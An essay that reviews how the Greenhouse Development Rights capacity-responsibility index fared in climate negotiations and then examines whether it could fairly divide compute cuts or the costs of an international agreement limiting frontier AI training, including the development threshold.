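# Applying the Greenhouse Development Rights Capacity-Responsibility Index to AI Limits

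## What became of the index in climate negotiations

The Greenhouse Development Rights (GDR) framework is a 2007 proposal for sharing the cost of climate protection among countries. It assigns each country a percentage of the global effort, called the Responsibility and Capacity Indicator (RCI), which combines the country's ability to pay with its past emissions. Capacity is the income that a country's people have above a set level. Responsibility is the country's emissions since a start date, less those linked to income below that level.

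No climate treaty has adopted this index. Campaign groups have made more lasting use of the index as a benchmark for the pledges that governments choose for themselves. This requires only a published method and some readers, and governments can ignore scores they dislike. For the index to work as a treaty formula, governments would have to agree on one definition and accept the resulting obligations.

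*The Right to Development in a Climate Constrained World* (Baer, Athanasiou and Kartha, 2007) offered the Greenhouse Development Rights framework as a reference for negotiators. It also argued that the most rational scheme would abolish the "annexes", the lists of countries attached to the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Annex I names the industrialised states, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets for those states alone.

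### From Bali to Copenhagen

The British charity Christian Aid and Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation published the framework in November 2007 with EcoEquity and the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), where its authors worked. Governments were about to negotiate a successor to Kyoto's first round of targets, which ran out in 2012. In the first published shares, the United States carried 34.3 percent of the global burden, the European Union 26.6, China 7.0 and India 0.3, while the least developed countries' share rounded to zero.

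Greenhouse Development Rights, the project's own website, reports a packed side event at the UN climate conference in Bali in December 2007, and discussion of the framework at six others. The site is partisan, but the events it lists are specific. Oxfam International joined the supporters in 2008. That October, about 140 people met in Chennai for an equity summit of the Climate Action Network, an international coalition of campaign groups. There the framework replaced Contraction and Convergence, a plan to bring all countries to equal emissions per person, as the main alternative. At the Poznań climate conference in December 2008, according to the project's website, people at the side event included the head of Mexico's delegation and staff from Norway's finance ministry and the UNFCCC secretariat. The German Greens endorsed the framework in their programme for the 2009 European elections,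 but neither this nor the earlier support committed any government to anything.

South Africa went further at talks in Bonn in March 2009, presenting several options for dividing emission cuts, one of which used a modified version of the index. The division covered only Annex I countries, so it did not include South Africa. Even in this reduced form, the index produced targets that, according to the website, some people found "challenging". The authors then also considered how to divide cuts within Annex I, in their background paper for a meeting of campaign groups before Copenhagen.

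At Copenhagen in December 2009, rich countries promised $100 billion a year in climate finance, a figure that was not based on any index. They did not deliver that sum until at least 2022. The Civil Society Equity Review's *Inequity, Inequality, Inaction* (2025), the latest in a series of annual assessments endorsed by a large group of campaign organisations, describes the figure as a political number with no basis in need or equity.

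The framework kept its reputation after that defeat. In *Sachs and Someshwar* (2012), the Greenhouse Development Rights (GDR) project welcomed a working paper in which Jeffrey Sachs and Shiv Someshwar of Columbia University called GDR the most widely discussed approach to sharing the effort. The project replied that this was true only in policy circles, and that the general public probably knew per-person schemes better. Sachs and Someshwar did not use the index in their own proposal for filling the Green Climate Fund. They suggested a conventional UN assessment with broad income brackets and no term for past emissions. The GDR project thought this was too simple and also, possibly, "about the best we can hope for".

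### Why one scale alarmed both sides

The problem for rich states was the size of their shares. The RCI divides a global total without limiting a country's portion to what it can cut within its own borders. The Civil Society Equity Review puts the US fair share for 2035 at 29 to 38 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent per person below projected emissions, while Americans now emit about 17 tonnes each. The comparison is loose because the cut is measured from projected rather than current emissions, but that difference cannot account for a gap of nearly 12 tonnes at the lower end. Even if the United States emitted nothing, it would have to pay for cuts elsewhere to meet its share.

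The Climate Equity Reference Project, which grew out of the GDR work, is designed to let each country decide how much of its share to carry out at home and how much to fund abroad. Baer and colleagues thought the costs were bearable. They calculated that if the whole programme cost 1 percent of gross world product, Americans above the development threshold (the income below which a person owes nothing) would owe an average of $780 each a year, compared with $142 in China and $51 in India. At 3 percent, those figures would triple.

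Under the index, developing states stood to lose the division between Annex I and other countries. A country outside Annex I has no Kyoto target, however rich it becomes, and Baer and colleagues observed that nearly every such country has a short-term interest in refusing to "graduate". To show how poorly the division matched capacity and responsibility, they ranked countries by RCI per person above the threshold. Qatar came second, Singapore fourth and South Korea 32nd, all ahead of the Annex I members Russia, at 48th, and Belarus, at 76th. A new Annex I made up of the top 40 countries, the same number as in the existing one, would have accounted for close to 80 percent of the global RCI.

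Baer (2013) points out in *The greenhouse development rights framework for global burden sharing* that the framework removes the sharp distinction between Annex I countries and the rest. It calculates a rich person's obligation the same way in every country, and every country has some wealthy people, so every country has a positive obligation. China, which had no numerical obligation under Kyoto, would have had one under the framework. Its 7 percent in the 2007 figures was a larger national share than Germany's or Britain's. The average obligation of a Chinese person above the threshold was less than a fifth of an American's, but treaties bind states, so a Chinese negotiator would have had to present the national total at home.

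### The 2013 proposal for a reference framework

In 2007 the authors had complained that Southern negotiators were missing chances to propose their own burden-sharing system. The nearest thing to such a proposal came in 2013, while governments were drafting the agreement due in Paris in 2015. Raman recorded the debate in Bonn in *ADP*, a June 2013 Third World Network bulletin named after the negotiating group.

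Gambia, speaking for the least developed countries, called for an "equity reference framework" with indicators for historical responsibility, development needs and vulnerability. It also called for a group of experts to work out the methods. South Africa and Kenya supported the proposal. South Africa described the framework as a non-binding way for governments to compare each pledge with a fair effort in advance. Ethiopia wanted a much stricter system that would calculate an emission right for every country, taking into account emissions since 1751.

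The United States feared that indicators would be divisive and undermine universal participation, and it argued that each country must be able to regard its own contribution as fair. Japan called fairness a subjective value on which agreement was not realistic. Norway did not want indicators applied mechanically. The European Union could accept indicators for assessing pledges but saw no need to negotiate them, and it had concerns about the ones that developing countries proposed. Singapore urged caution, arguing that the Convention was already the ultimate reference framework and that choosing indicators was a political judgement. Singapore was fourth in the 2007 ranking, so it had an interest in making this argument, though that does not make the argument wrong.

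By this time the campaigners were also distancing themselves from a formula. Climate Action Network's *The Equity Review* (2013) denied outright that the reference framework was about a formula, and presented it as an aid to negotiating stronger pledges. A month later, Climate Action Network's *Towards Consensus on Equity* (2013) enthusiastically welcomed the interventions from Gambia, South Africa and Kenya.

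In October the African Group (2013) turned the idea into a formal submission, which Swaziland filed on its behalf. The proposal had three steps:

1. Governments determine the global effort that the agreed temperature goal requires, including adaptation, finance and technology.
2. They estimate each country's relative fair effort from historical responsibility, current capability and development needs. Several metrics together give a range for each country.
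3. They assess national commitments against both the global requirement and the fair-effort ranges, before the commitments take effect.

The submission did not name the GDR index, although an index of that type could have served as one of the metrics in the second step. It also kept the annexes. Annex I states would take on economy-wide emission cuts, while the others would depart from business as usual with outside support. This protected developing countries from the loss they risked under a single scale, but Baer and colleagues thought the most rational scheme would have abolished the annexes.

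The Group asked for an agenda item on science and equity at the Warsaw conference that November, but the Paris Agreement contained no formula. Ritz (2022), in *Towards a Methodology for Specifying States’ Mitigation Obligations*, notes that the agreement repeats the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" without specific guidelines for applying it to individual states. Ten years after Paris, the Civil Society Equity Review wrote that governments had never negotiated a precise definition.

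### A yardstick for pledges

Under the Paris system, each government writes its own pledge, called a "nationally determined contribution". This left room for outsiders to assess these pledges. The GDR authors had already built a tool for this, the Climate Equity Reference Calculator. Greenhouse Development Rights' *The road to Paris, the Climate Equity Reference Calculator, and you* (2014) shows that they were promoting it by July 2014.

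The calculator starts from a projection of global emissions without climate policy and subtracts a pathway that would meet a temperature goal. The difference is the global cut required each year. It then multiplies that cut by each country's RCI for the same year. If, for example, the projection were 60 billion tonnes and the pathway 40 billion, a country with an RCI of 10 percent would owe 2 billion tonnes of reductions, at home or abroad. RCIs change each year as economies grow, so no one has to decide when a country should move into a group with greater obligations.

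Users of SEI's *Climate Equity Reference Calculator* set the contested values themselves, including the relative weight of responsibility and capacity, the degree of progressivity (how much more heavily high incomes count), and the date from which past emissions count. SEI, which listed the tool as active in March 2025, says it does not produce a single correct result. The original GDR framework thus became one group of settings among many.

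The most prominent use of the method is the series of civil society reviews, which began shortly before the 2015 Paris conference. *Fair Shares, Finance, Transformation* (2024), a notice from CIDSE, an alliance of Catholic development agencies, reports that over 300 organisations backed the 2024 edition. CIDSE's *Inequity, Inequality, Inaction* (2025) reports that over 350 backed the next edition, released on 12 November 2025 at the COP30 conference in Belém. The reviewers use two settings of the calculator. "1850|High Progressivity" counts emissions from 1850 and weights the incomes of the rich heavily, while "1950|Medium Progressivity" counts emissions from 1950 and weights high incomes less heavily. A pledge passes if it reaches the range between the two results.

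The 2025 edition gives these figures for 2035, in tonnes of CO₂-equivalent per person below the projected level:

| Country | Fair-share range | Pledged cut |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 28.6–38.2 | 12.3–13.4 |
| Japan | 18.4–22.7 | 5.4 |
| European Union | 14.4–14.7 | 5.1–5.8 |
| Brazil | 3.7–4.0 | 0.0 |
| South Africa | 3.7–4.3 | 3.0–3.9 |
| China | 2.8–4.2 | 2.9–3.2 |

The American pledge is the one the previous administration submitted. For the European Union, China and South Africa, the reviewers used draft or indicative targets because none of the three had submitted a formal pledge by the review's cut-off date of 30 September 2025.

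The governments that score worst have not responded to their scores. The same edition revisits the fair shares calculated in 2015 and finds that by 2025 the Global North had cut emissions to about 2 tonnes per person below their projected level, while its fair share was a cut of 12 to 13 tonnes. The United States accounts for roughly half of the G7's accumulated shortfall. Because the index has no means of enforcement, this record is more a sign of weak political influence than of inaccuracy.

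Fair-share numbers of this general kind have gained some force only in court. In the *Urgenda* case of 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the state to cut emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. Ritz traces that figure to a table from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which condensed 16 studies of equitable effort into a range of 25 to 40 percent for developed countries. The judges did not have to choose an equity formula, because they relied partly on the Dutch government's earlier acceptance of the target and its failure to justify dropping it. Claimants in later cases have turned to the Climate Action Tracker, which combines many fairness studies.

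### Criticisms and replies

Singapore's remark that choosing indicators is a political judgement applies to the index's parameters. Someone has to pick the threshold, the weights and the start year, and each choice moves money between countries. The index's developers have never denied this. In 2007 they wrote that they did not presume their version to be "the last word". The Civil Society Equity Review says that the right progressivity and start year are matters for debate, and that the underlying framework can express benchmarks that are "not defensibly fair". This answer works for a yardstick, whose users can publish a range of results and show what drives it, but not for a treaty formula, which needs one setting. The top of the reviewers' range is higher than the bottom by a third for the United States and by a half for China.

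India raised a more fundamental objection at Bonn, although it was speaking about equity in general and, in Raman's account, did not mention the index. It rejected any agreement that would set ambition by financial resources alone, or apply differentiation "dynamically" according to capability. It said this would transfer developed countries' commitments to developing ones. China also treated the historical responsibility of developed countries as central. The index partly answers this complaint, since it counts past emissions alongside income and exempts the poor. But it also does what India objected to, because it recalculates every year and raises a country's share as its people cross the threshold. India's share was only 0.3 percent in 2007, but accepting the method would have meant accepting every later figure too.

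The index assigns obligations to wealthy people in poor countries on the same basis as wealthy people elsewhere. In defending this, Baer and colleagues accused Americans who asked "What about China?" of letting the American rich hide behind the Chinese rich, and criticised Indian officials for conflating the needs of the country's poor with the goal of fast economic growth. Later figures suggest that the obligation on Southern elites is real but modest. The Civil Society Equity Review projects that by 2035, 31 percent of Americans will belong to the richest 5 percent of the world's population, compared with 7 percent of Chinese and 1.4 percent of Indians. The United Arab Emirates is an exception, since under the more progressive setting its share per person is second only to that of the United States among the countries assessed.

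The index has a weakness that its authors' replies do not remove. It adds up what rich individuals owe and assigns the total to their government, but it does not control whom that government taxes. The Review insists that national policy must place most of the obligation on the richest people in each country. Yet a state could meet its whole share through a fuel tax that falls on the poor without changing its score.

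Projected baselines are harder to defend than elite obligations. Each country's fair share is a cut below projected emissions, so whether the country meets it depends partly on an old forecast. The 2025 edition credits India with 0.38 tonnes of reduction per person against a share of 0.02 to 0.12, and China with 1.55 tonnes against 1.25 to 1.66. Both reductions are measured from baselines that the reviewers projected in 2015. If they had forecast slower growth in Chinese emissions, China would have received less credit for the same actual emissions. Its share would also have shrunk somewhat, because the global cut to be divided would have been smaller. A no-policy baseline does have the advantage that a country's early climate measures count towards its share instead of lowering the level from which its next cut starts.

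The 2007 index counted emissions only from 1990. In its presentation at Bonn, Brazil calculated that Annex I countries caused 89.65 percent of the temperature increase attributable to carbon dioxide emitted between 1850 and 1990. In the 2007 tables, high-income countries produced 52.7 percent of emissions from 1990 to 2005. The two figures cover different groups of countries and measure different things, but they indicate that the 1990 start date reduced rich countries' share of responsibility. The development threshold partly offset this reduction by excluding the emissions of people below it, which raised the high-income share of responsibility to 76.9 percent.

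The framework's proponents conceded this criticism in practice. The calculator lets users choose the start year, and the reviewers use 1850 and 1950. Compared with the 1950 setting, the 1850 setting raises the American share for 2035 and lowers the Chinese share. It is also more progressive, so readers cannot tell from the published range how much of the difference comes from the start year.

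## What the index would divide under AI limits

The Responsibility and Capacity Indicator is a percentage, so anyone who applies it to AI must first choose a total to divide. Climate negotiators could divide either the tonnes of emissions that the world has to avoid or the money needed to avoid them and to adapt to the remaining warming. For AI limits, the total could similarly be the computing power that states agree to give up or the money that the agreement costs. The two choices led to similar results in climate policy, but they differ for AI because a rich country's share of the world's frontier compute can be larger than any share of the burden that the index would assign it.

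### What recent proposals would limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has published a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would stop work towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They would ban every training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps developers use to measure a run's size. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need none. Developers could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training to existing models. The ceiling is low enough that, by the paper's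 count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025.

Controls on chips would help enforce these limits. Each party would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips into a declared facility, where inspectors could check how operators use the cluster. The parties would also ban research that makes training more efficient, because the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last decades.

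"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, is far more modest. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They want the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, but they do not call for a stop or a pause. They write that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The purpose of a delay would be to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, according to a passage of the letter reproduced by the blogger Reece (2026).

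The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, launched an open letter in late 2025 that falls between these two in ambition, though not in detail. Its signatories, who number over 50,000 according to the AI Safety Newsletter, want a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it.

None of these proposals sets a total amount of compute for the index to divide. The two letters contain no national limits, and the MIRI ceiling applies to each training run wherever it takes place, so it is the same for a country with one data centre as for a country with a hundred. The closest thing to a divisible total is a limit on the world's annual production of AI chips, which the coalition's governing council could set under Scher and colleagues' proposal. Someone would then have to decide who received the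 chips. Anyone who wants to use the index to share out a compute cut therefore has to assume another kind of agreement that caps the total amount of frontier compute.

### What the limits would cost

Verification is the most visible expense. Scher and colleagues list resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and repeat runs of declared workloads, as well as the work of national intelligence services. For comparison, they cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. Secure controls built into the chips could replace some inspectors, but would take an estimated two to five years to develop. The members of the coalition's governing council would fund its regular budget. At first these would be only the United States and China, which would settle the scale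 of contributions between them.

A halt achieves little if nobody uses the time to make AI safer. One of the MIRI draft's conditions for lifting the restrictions is that researchers have, over several years, built a record of solving problems in alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. That research costs money, as do the security measures that "Pacing the Frontier" calls for. Every country would benefit from the results whether or not it had paid for them, which is the usual argument for a common fund.

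Forgone income is harder to count. AI companies would lose what the banned models might have earned, and their customers would lose the use of those models. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would sacrifice beneficial capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. Much milder restrictions have already interrupted business. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

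Another cost is compensation, which could go to chip owners, researchers or whole countries. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or some $31,000 each, so a data centre with 100,000 of them would hold about $3.1 billion worth of chips. Most owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models under supervision. But where inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, operators would have to switch them off, and American owners might then claim payment under the constitutional rule on taking private property. For researchers, Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. Paying each of them $500,000 a year to work on something else (an assumed salary, to show the scale) would cost $2.5 billion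 a year.

Countries without frontier developers would lose out too, because they would go without the better medical or agricultural tools they had expected to buy. They could still use today's systems, and the MIRI draft offers members access to chips for permitted purposes. This partial evidence is not enough to estimate the cost of an agreement.

*The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework* (Baer, Athanasiou and colleagues, second edition, 2008) treats the total cost of climate protection as very uncertain, so it calculates what each country would owe for every 1 percent of gross world product that the programme might cost. In its projection for 2020, 1 percent is $944 billion. The United States would owe $275 billion of that, the European Union $216 billion, China $98 billion, India $11 billion, and the least developed countries together about $1 billion. The index can divide the cost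 of AI limits in the same way before anyone knows the total.

### Bills and cuts

Baer and colleagues described two uses of their indicator, the RCI. In the first, each country pays into an international fund an amount equal to its RCI multiplied by the fund's total needs. In the second, each country receives an emission target equal to its baseline emissions minus its RCI share of the global cut. The later online calculator sets targets the same way.

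The first calculation needs only the burden share and the total. The second also needs the country's baseline, which is how much it would have emitted or computed without a limit. The baseline is decisive for compute but makes little practical difference for climate, because a country that finds its target too hard to meet at home can pay for reductions elsewhere.

Suppose that states agree to reduce the world's frontier compute by a fraction *g* of the baseline total. A country has a share *s* of the baseline and a share *r* of the burden. If the world's baseline is 1, then:

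1. The country starts with *s*.
2. It must give up *rg*, its share of the global cut, which leaves it with *s* − *rg*.
3. The world as a whole keeps 1 − *g*.
4. The country's share of the permitted compute is therefore (*s* − *rg*)/(1 − *g*).

Subtracting the original share *s* from this result gives the change in the country's share, *g*(*s* − *r*)/(1 − *g*). The change is positive whenever *r* is smaller than *s*, so a country whose share of the compute exceeds its share of the burden ends up with a larger share of what remains. A deeper global cut makes this gain larger.

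This example shows how strong the effect can be, using illustrative numbers that are not estimates for any real country. A leading country has 75 percent of baseline compute and bears 50 percent of the burden of a 40 percent global cut. The table sets the world's baseline at 100 units.

| | Leading country | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline compute | 75 | 25 |
| Cut owed | 20 | 20 |
| Compute kept | 55 | 5 |
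| Loss as a share of own baseline | 27% | 80% |
| Share of permitted compute | 92% | 8% |

Although the leader accepts half of the world's burden, its share of permitted compute rises from 75 to about 92 percent. The other countries lose four fifths of the compute they would have had. If the global cut were 50 percent instead, they would lose all of it.

In the climate index, the same rule worked against the United States. Baer and colleagues projected American emissions of about 1,640 million tonnes of carbon in 2020. The United States had 29 percent of the burden and the world needed a cut of 3.7 billion tonnes, so the American obligation was about 1,080 million tonnes, two thirds of its projected emissions. By 2030 the obligation exceeded the country's projected emissions, which made its allowance negative. An allowance can fall below zero only if *rg* is greater than *s*, and since *g*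 is less than 1, *r* must then also be greater than *s*. The United States had a larger share of the burden than of emissions, so its share of permitted emissions shrank as the cut deepened.

The formula limits how far the AI leader's share of the burden can be raised. In the 2008 edition, the RCI is the simple average of a country's share of world capacity and its share of world responsibility. Baer and colleagues put the American share of capacity at 29.7 percent in 2010. If a country with that capacity also bore all of the world's responsibility for AI risk, its RCI would still be only about 65 percent. If measurement showed that this country held 75 percent of the compute, its share of the compute would still rise after the cut. To prevent that, whoever adapts the index would have to give responsibility much more weight than capacity, or measure capacity by something other than income.

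Governments asked to give up 80 percent of their compute so that the leader could increase its share would have good reason to stay out of the agreement. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must extend to every country, since a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months if the United States paused alone. Inspectors would have fewer countries to watch if one held nearly all the permitted compute, but that would not make up for losing the agreement.

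Countries would also gain by exaggerating their compute forecasts. Baer and colleagues called emission baselines "notoriously difficult to define and impossible to accurately forecast", and expected negotiators to game them. If the cap on total compute is fixed, a country that adds 10 units to its claimed baseline also adds 10 units to the global cut, but bears only its own share of them. With an RCI of 50 percent it gains 5 units of allowance, and with an RCI of 5 percent it gains 9.5. Power stations and factories put some limit on what a government can claim about future emissions, but a government could raise its compute forecast by announcing data centres that nobody had yet financed.

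### Rich countries with little compute

The opposite problem affects a wealthy state that has never built much AI infrastructure. For example, a country with 1 percent of baseline compute and 5 percent of the burden would owe 2 units under a global cut of 40 percent but have only 1, so its allowance would be minus 1. It would have to shut down all its frontier compute and pay another country to give up one more unit.

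Negative allowances were a deliberate part of the climate design. Rich countries with high obligations were to pay for reductions in poorer countries, which could then develop with cleaner energy that they could not afford alone. In the 2020 projection, China paid for cuts of about 380 million tonnes of carbon, and other countries paid for about 350 million more in China.

Under a compute cut, a scheme meant to make the rich help the poor would have a small rich state with almost no part in frontier AI paying the country that dominates it. Suppose the leading country still has 75 percent of compute and 50 percent of the burden, and the remaining countries together have 24 percent of compute and 45 percent of the burden. After the cut, the leader has an allowance of 55 units, the remaining countries have 6, and the small rich state is one unit short. The leader holds about nine tenths of the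 allowances for sale and could largely set the price. The scheme's designer could set a minimum allowance of zero, but another country would then have to absorb the leftover cut, and the index does not determine which.

Trading is also poorly suited to AI limits, because the danger depends on the size of individual training runs as well as on total compute. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted, so moving a reduction from one country to another leaves the climate no worse off. A hundred training runs of 10²² FLOP use as much computation as one run of 10²⁴, but Scher and colleagues regard models trained at the smaller scale as innocuous so far and set their prohibition at the larger one. If a government could buy enough allowances to exceed the limit on a single run, the risk could rise even if the world total stayed the same.

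Baer and colleagues similarly worried that wealthy states would pay to avoid making changes at home under a climate agreement. They suggested that rich countries might have to make at least part of their reductions domestically. The AI equivalent is a ceiling on every run that applies no matter how many allowances a state buys. But most of the safety would then come from the ceiling rather than the allowances.

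### The use that survives

The index is a workable way to share costs. A country with an RCI of 50 percent pays half the cost of inspections and safety research, and its payment does not change anyone's share of compute. The rich state with few chips pays 5 percent and has no negative allowance. No government has to predict how many data centres it would have built without limits. The limits on training can be the same everywhere, as Scher and colleagues propose, with the index used only to divide the cost. Each country's share would then depend on the measures of capacity and responsibility that the builder chooses.

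The shared bill has to exclude lost income, however, or the problem with the compute cut will recur in the payments. Suppose, again for illustration, that inspections, research and compensation cost $20 billion a year, and that the ban also costs the leading country's companies $80 billion in lost income and companies elsewhere $20 billion. If all $120 billion counts as shared cost, the leader's half is $60 billion. It has already lost $80 billion, so the other countries owe it $20 billion for stopping work that the agreement treats as a danger to them.

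The leader could fairly object that a bill excluding its lost income leaves out most of what it gives up. It might refuse to join without some recognition of that loss, and negotiators might decide to pay it to participate. That would be a political bargain with one country, which an index of capacity and responsibility would not justify. Compensating poorer countries that lose access to expected benefits fits the index much better. Baer and colleagues included the cost of adapting to climate damage in the total they divided, on the same principle that those who can pay should protect those who cannot.

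A shared bill would also weaken the link between paying and deciding in the MIRI draft, where Scher and colleagues give the first two council members both the costs and the vetoes. The index would bill many more governments. In the climate projection for 2020, the European Union's share of the burden was 22.9 percent and China's was 10.4 percent. An AI index would produce different numbers, but the European Union would surely still owe a substantial amount, and it would have no initial seat on the council that adopts the budget. The draft allows the council to expand, and governments that receive large bills would probably agree to pay only if they got a seat.

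## Whether the development threshold carries over

The development threshold excludes subsistence income and subsistence emissions from the climate index. Baer and colleagues set it at $7,500 per person per year, a quarter above a global poverty line from the economist Lant Pritchett. Someone with an income of $10,000 adds $2,500 to their country's capacity, and someone with $5,000 adds nothing. The index calculates responsibility the same way, subtracting emissions from consumption below the threshold. According to the 2008 edition, about 70 percent of the world's people lived below the threshold, and they had caused only about 15 percent of cumulative emissions.

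The income exemption can carry over to AI limits almost unchanged, but the exemption from responsibility would have almost no effect, because poor households do not train frontier models.

### Exempting income

The case for exempting subsistence income depends on who pays, not on what the money buys. Baer and colleagues borrow it from domestic taxation. Poor people spend most of their income on necessities, so they must give up food or medicine to pay a dollar of tax, while a rich person gives up some luxury. This holds whether the dollar pays for a wind turbine or a camera in a data centre.

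The table shows how much the exemption matters when the earlier illustrative bill of $20 billion a year is divided according to capacity alone. The shares with the exemption are Baer and colleagues' projections for 2010. The other figures are new calculations from their population and income data, not estimates of what anyone would owe today.

| | Share of all income | Share of income above threshold | Owed without exemption | Owed with exemption |
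|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.7% | 29.7% | $4.1bn | $5.9bn |
| European Union | 22.4% | 28.8% | $4.5bn | $5.8bn |
| China | 11.7% | 5.8% | $2.3bn | $1.2bn |
| India | 4.9% | 0.7% | $1.0bn | $0.1bn |
| Least developed countries | 1.5% | 0.1% | $0.3bn | $0.02bn |

An American negotiator could object that AI limits are too cheap to need this protection. World income in the same projections was $68 trillion, so a flat levy raising $20 billion would take about 30 cents a year from someone living on $1,000. A climate programme costing 1 percent of world income would take $10. The objection has some force, since losing 30 cents a year would not make anyone go hungry. But governments would pay from their budgets, and $300 million a year would be noticeable to the health and education ministries of the least developed countries. The total cost is also unknown, and a halt might last for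 decades. An exemption agreed at the start would protect poor people if costs turned out higher than expected.

Part of the original reasoning for the development threshold does not carry over to AI. Baer and colleagues wanted the threshold to mark the point at which people have some discretionary income and also contribute appreciably to the problem. But a person on $75,000 a year contributes hardly more to frontier AI training than a person on $7,500, so the level has to be justified by ability to pay alone. Baer and colleagues had already defended it on that ground, because it was close to the income at which people in China and India begin to have money to spare.

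### The threshold in current prices

The $7,500 is in dollars adjusted for purchasing power parity (PPP), which correct for price differences between countries. Economists call them international dollars, and one of them buys what a US dollar bought in the United States in a given base year. US inflation can therefore update the threshold:

1. $7,500 a year is $20.55 a day.
2. The base year is probably 2005. The 2008 edition adopted new World Bank price comparisons and set the threshold beside average incomes for 2005.
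3. The US consumer price index rose from 195.3 in 2005 to 271.0 in 2021, a factor of 1.39.
4. The threshold is then about $28.50 a day, or $10,400 a year, in 2021 international dollars. In 2024 prices it is about $12,000 a year.

The year 2021 is convenient because the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) also uses it. To set its line for extreme poverty, the Bank converted the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries into 2021 international dollars and took the median. The median was Burkina Faso's $3.04, which the Bank rounded to $3.00. Two higher lines represent what middle-income countries typically count as poverty.

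| Line | 2021 international dollars a day |
|---|---|
| Extreme poverty | 3.00 |
| Typical of lower-middle-income countries | 4.20 |
| Typical of upper-middle-income countries | 8.30 |
| Updated development threshold | 28.50 |

The development threshold is more than three times the World Bank's highest poverty line, $8.30 a day, so it exempts far more people than that line would. In 2022, about 838 million people lived on less than $3.00 a day and 3.8 billion on less than $8.30.

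Adjusting the threshold for US inflation gives a cautious figure of $26 a day by 2017. If it had instead risen in step with the World Bank's extreme poverty line, it would have reached $35. The Bank set that line at $1.25 in 2005 dollars and later at $1.90 in 2011 dollars, and Our World in Data's *From $1.90 to $2.15 a day* explains that the next figure, $2.15 in 2017 dollars, buys broadly the same goods as $1.90 did. The two results differ because new price surveys also change estimates of how far money goes in poor countries. The poverty line cannot be used this way past 2017, because the Bank's 2025 update raised it by some 40 percent, which the Bank says is significantly more than price changes explain.

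The lower figure has independent support. *Raising the Bar* (2025), a draft paper on global poverty lines, notes that the World Bank now measures a "prosperity gap" against a standard of $25 a day, almost the same as the threshold's $26 in 2017 dollars. In the 2026 version, Pritchett and Viarengo treat the extreme poverty line as a lower bound and ask where an upper bound should lie. They also warn that the lowest line makes countries appear to have largely solved poverty while many of their people are still far from secure.

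The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. The World Bank relies on household surveys, but the index distributes a country's whole gross domestic product, including money that governments and companies spend, across its people. A person with $28.50 a day in the index would probably have less than that in a survey.

### Why the exemption from blame fails

Baer and colleagues assumed that, within a country, emissions rise in proportion to consumption and consumption in proportion to income, rather than measuring each household's emissions. If 70 percent of a country's income lies below the threshold, the index therefore excludes 70 percent of its emissions. China was roughly in this situation in the projection for 2010. India and Japan had similar cumulative emissions from 1990 to 2010, but the index assigned Japan 7.3 percent of the world's responsibility and India 0.3 percent.

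The assumption is crude but sensible for carbon, because nearly everyone burns fuel to cook, keep warm and travel, and richer people burn more. SEI still assigns a country's consumption emissions to individuals by income alone, although it now sets a minimum and a maximum per person.

Frontier compute does not follow household income in this way, because a few companies buy it. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) gives a reported training cost of around $80 million for Meta's Llama 3. The Chinese company DeepSeek claimed to have trained a competitive model in late 2024 for about $6 million, but a household near the threshold could not afford even that.

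Applying the climate formula to AI anyway would discount training runs arbitrarily. With the 2010 incomes, a training run in China would count at about 30 percent of its size and an identical run in the United States at about 84 percent. A Chinese AI company would get the larger discount because Chinese farmers are poor, even though the farmers neither ordered the run nor needed it to live.

Limits on frontier training target new, more capable models, and a student who asks a chatbot for help with chemistry can use an existing one. This weakens one argument for the exemption, which is that companies train models because they expect customers, some of whom are poor, so part of the compute in each training run could count as serving basic needs.

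Small models built for local needs are the closest thing to subsistence training. Effoduh and colleagues mention Masakhane, a collective of African researchers who share data and models for African languages that large companies neglect. If only runs above a high threshold count as frontier compute, work like this doesn't add to a country's responsibility, so the AI index can count all frontier compute without an income-based exemption.

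### What a right to development would protect

Removing the exemption from blame leaves a gap, because in the climate framework it protected poor countries' need to expand their energy supply. They had to do so to develop, and the proven ways of doing it raised emissions. An AI agreement that protects a right to development has to identify the equivalent need.

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Right to Development in 1986. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) describes the right as entitling all peoples and individuals to "participate in, contribute to, and enjoy" economic, social, cultural and political development. Governments reaffirmed the right at a world conference in 1993, and the African human rights charter includes it, but its standing has long been more contested than that of cultural rights.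 Baer and colleagues use a narrower version that belongs only to individuals and covers a modest, dignified level of well-being. They explicitly exclude a right to economic growth as such.

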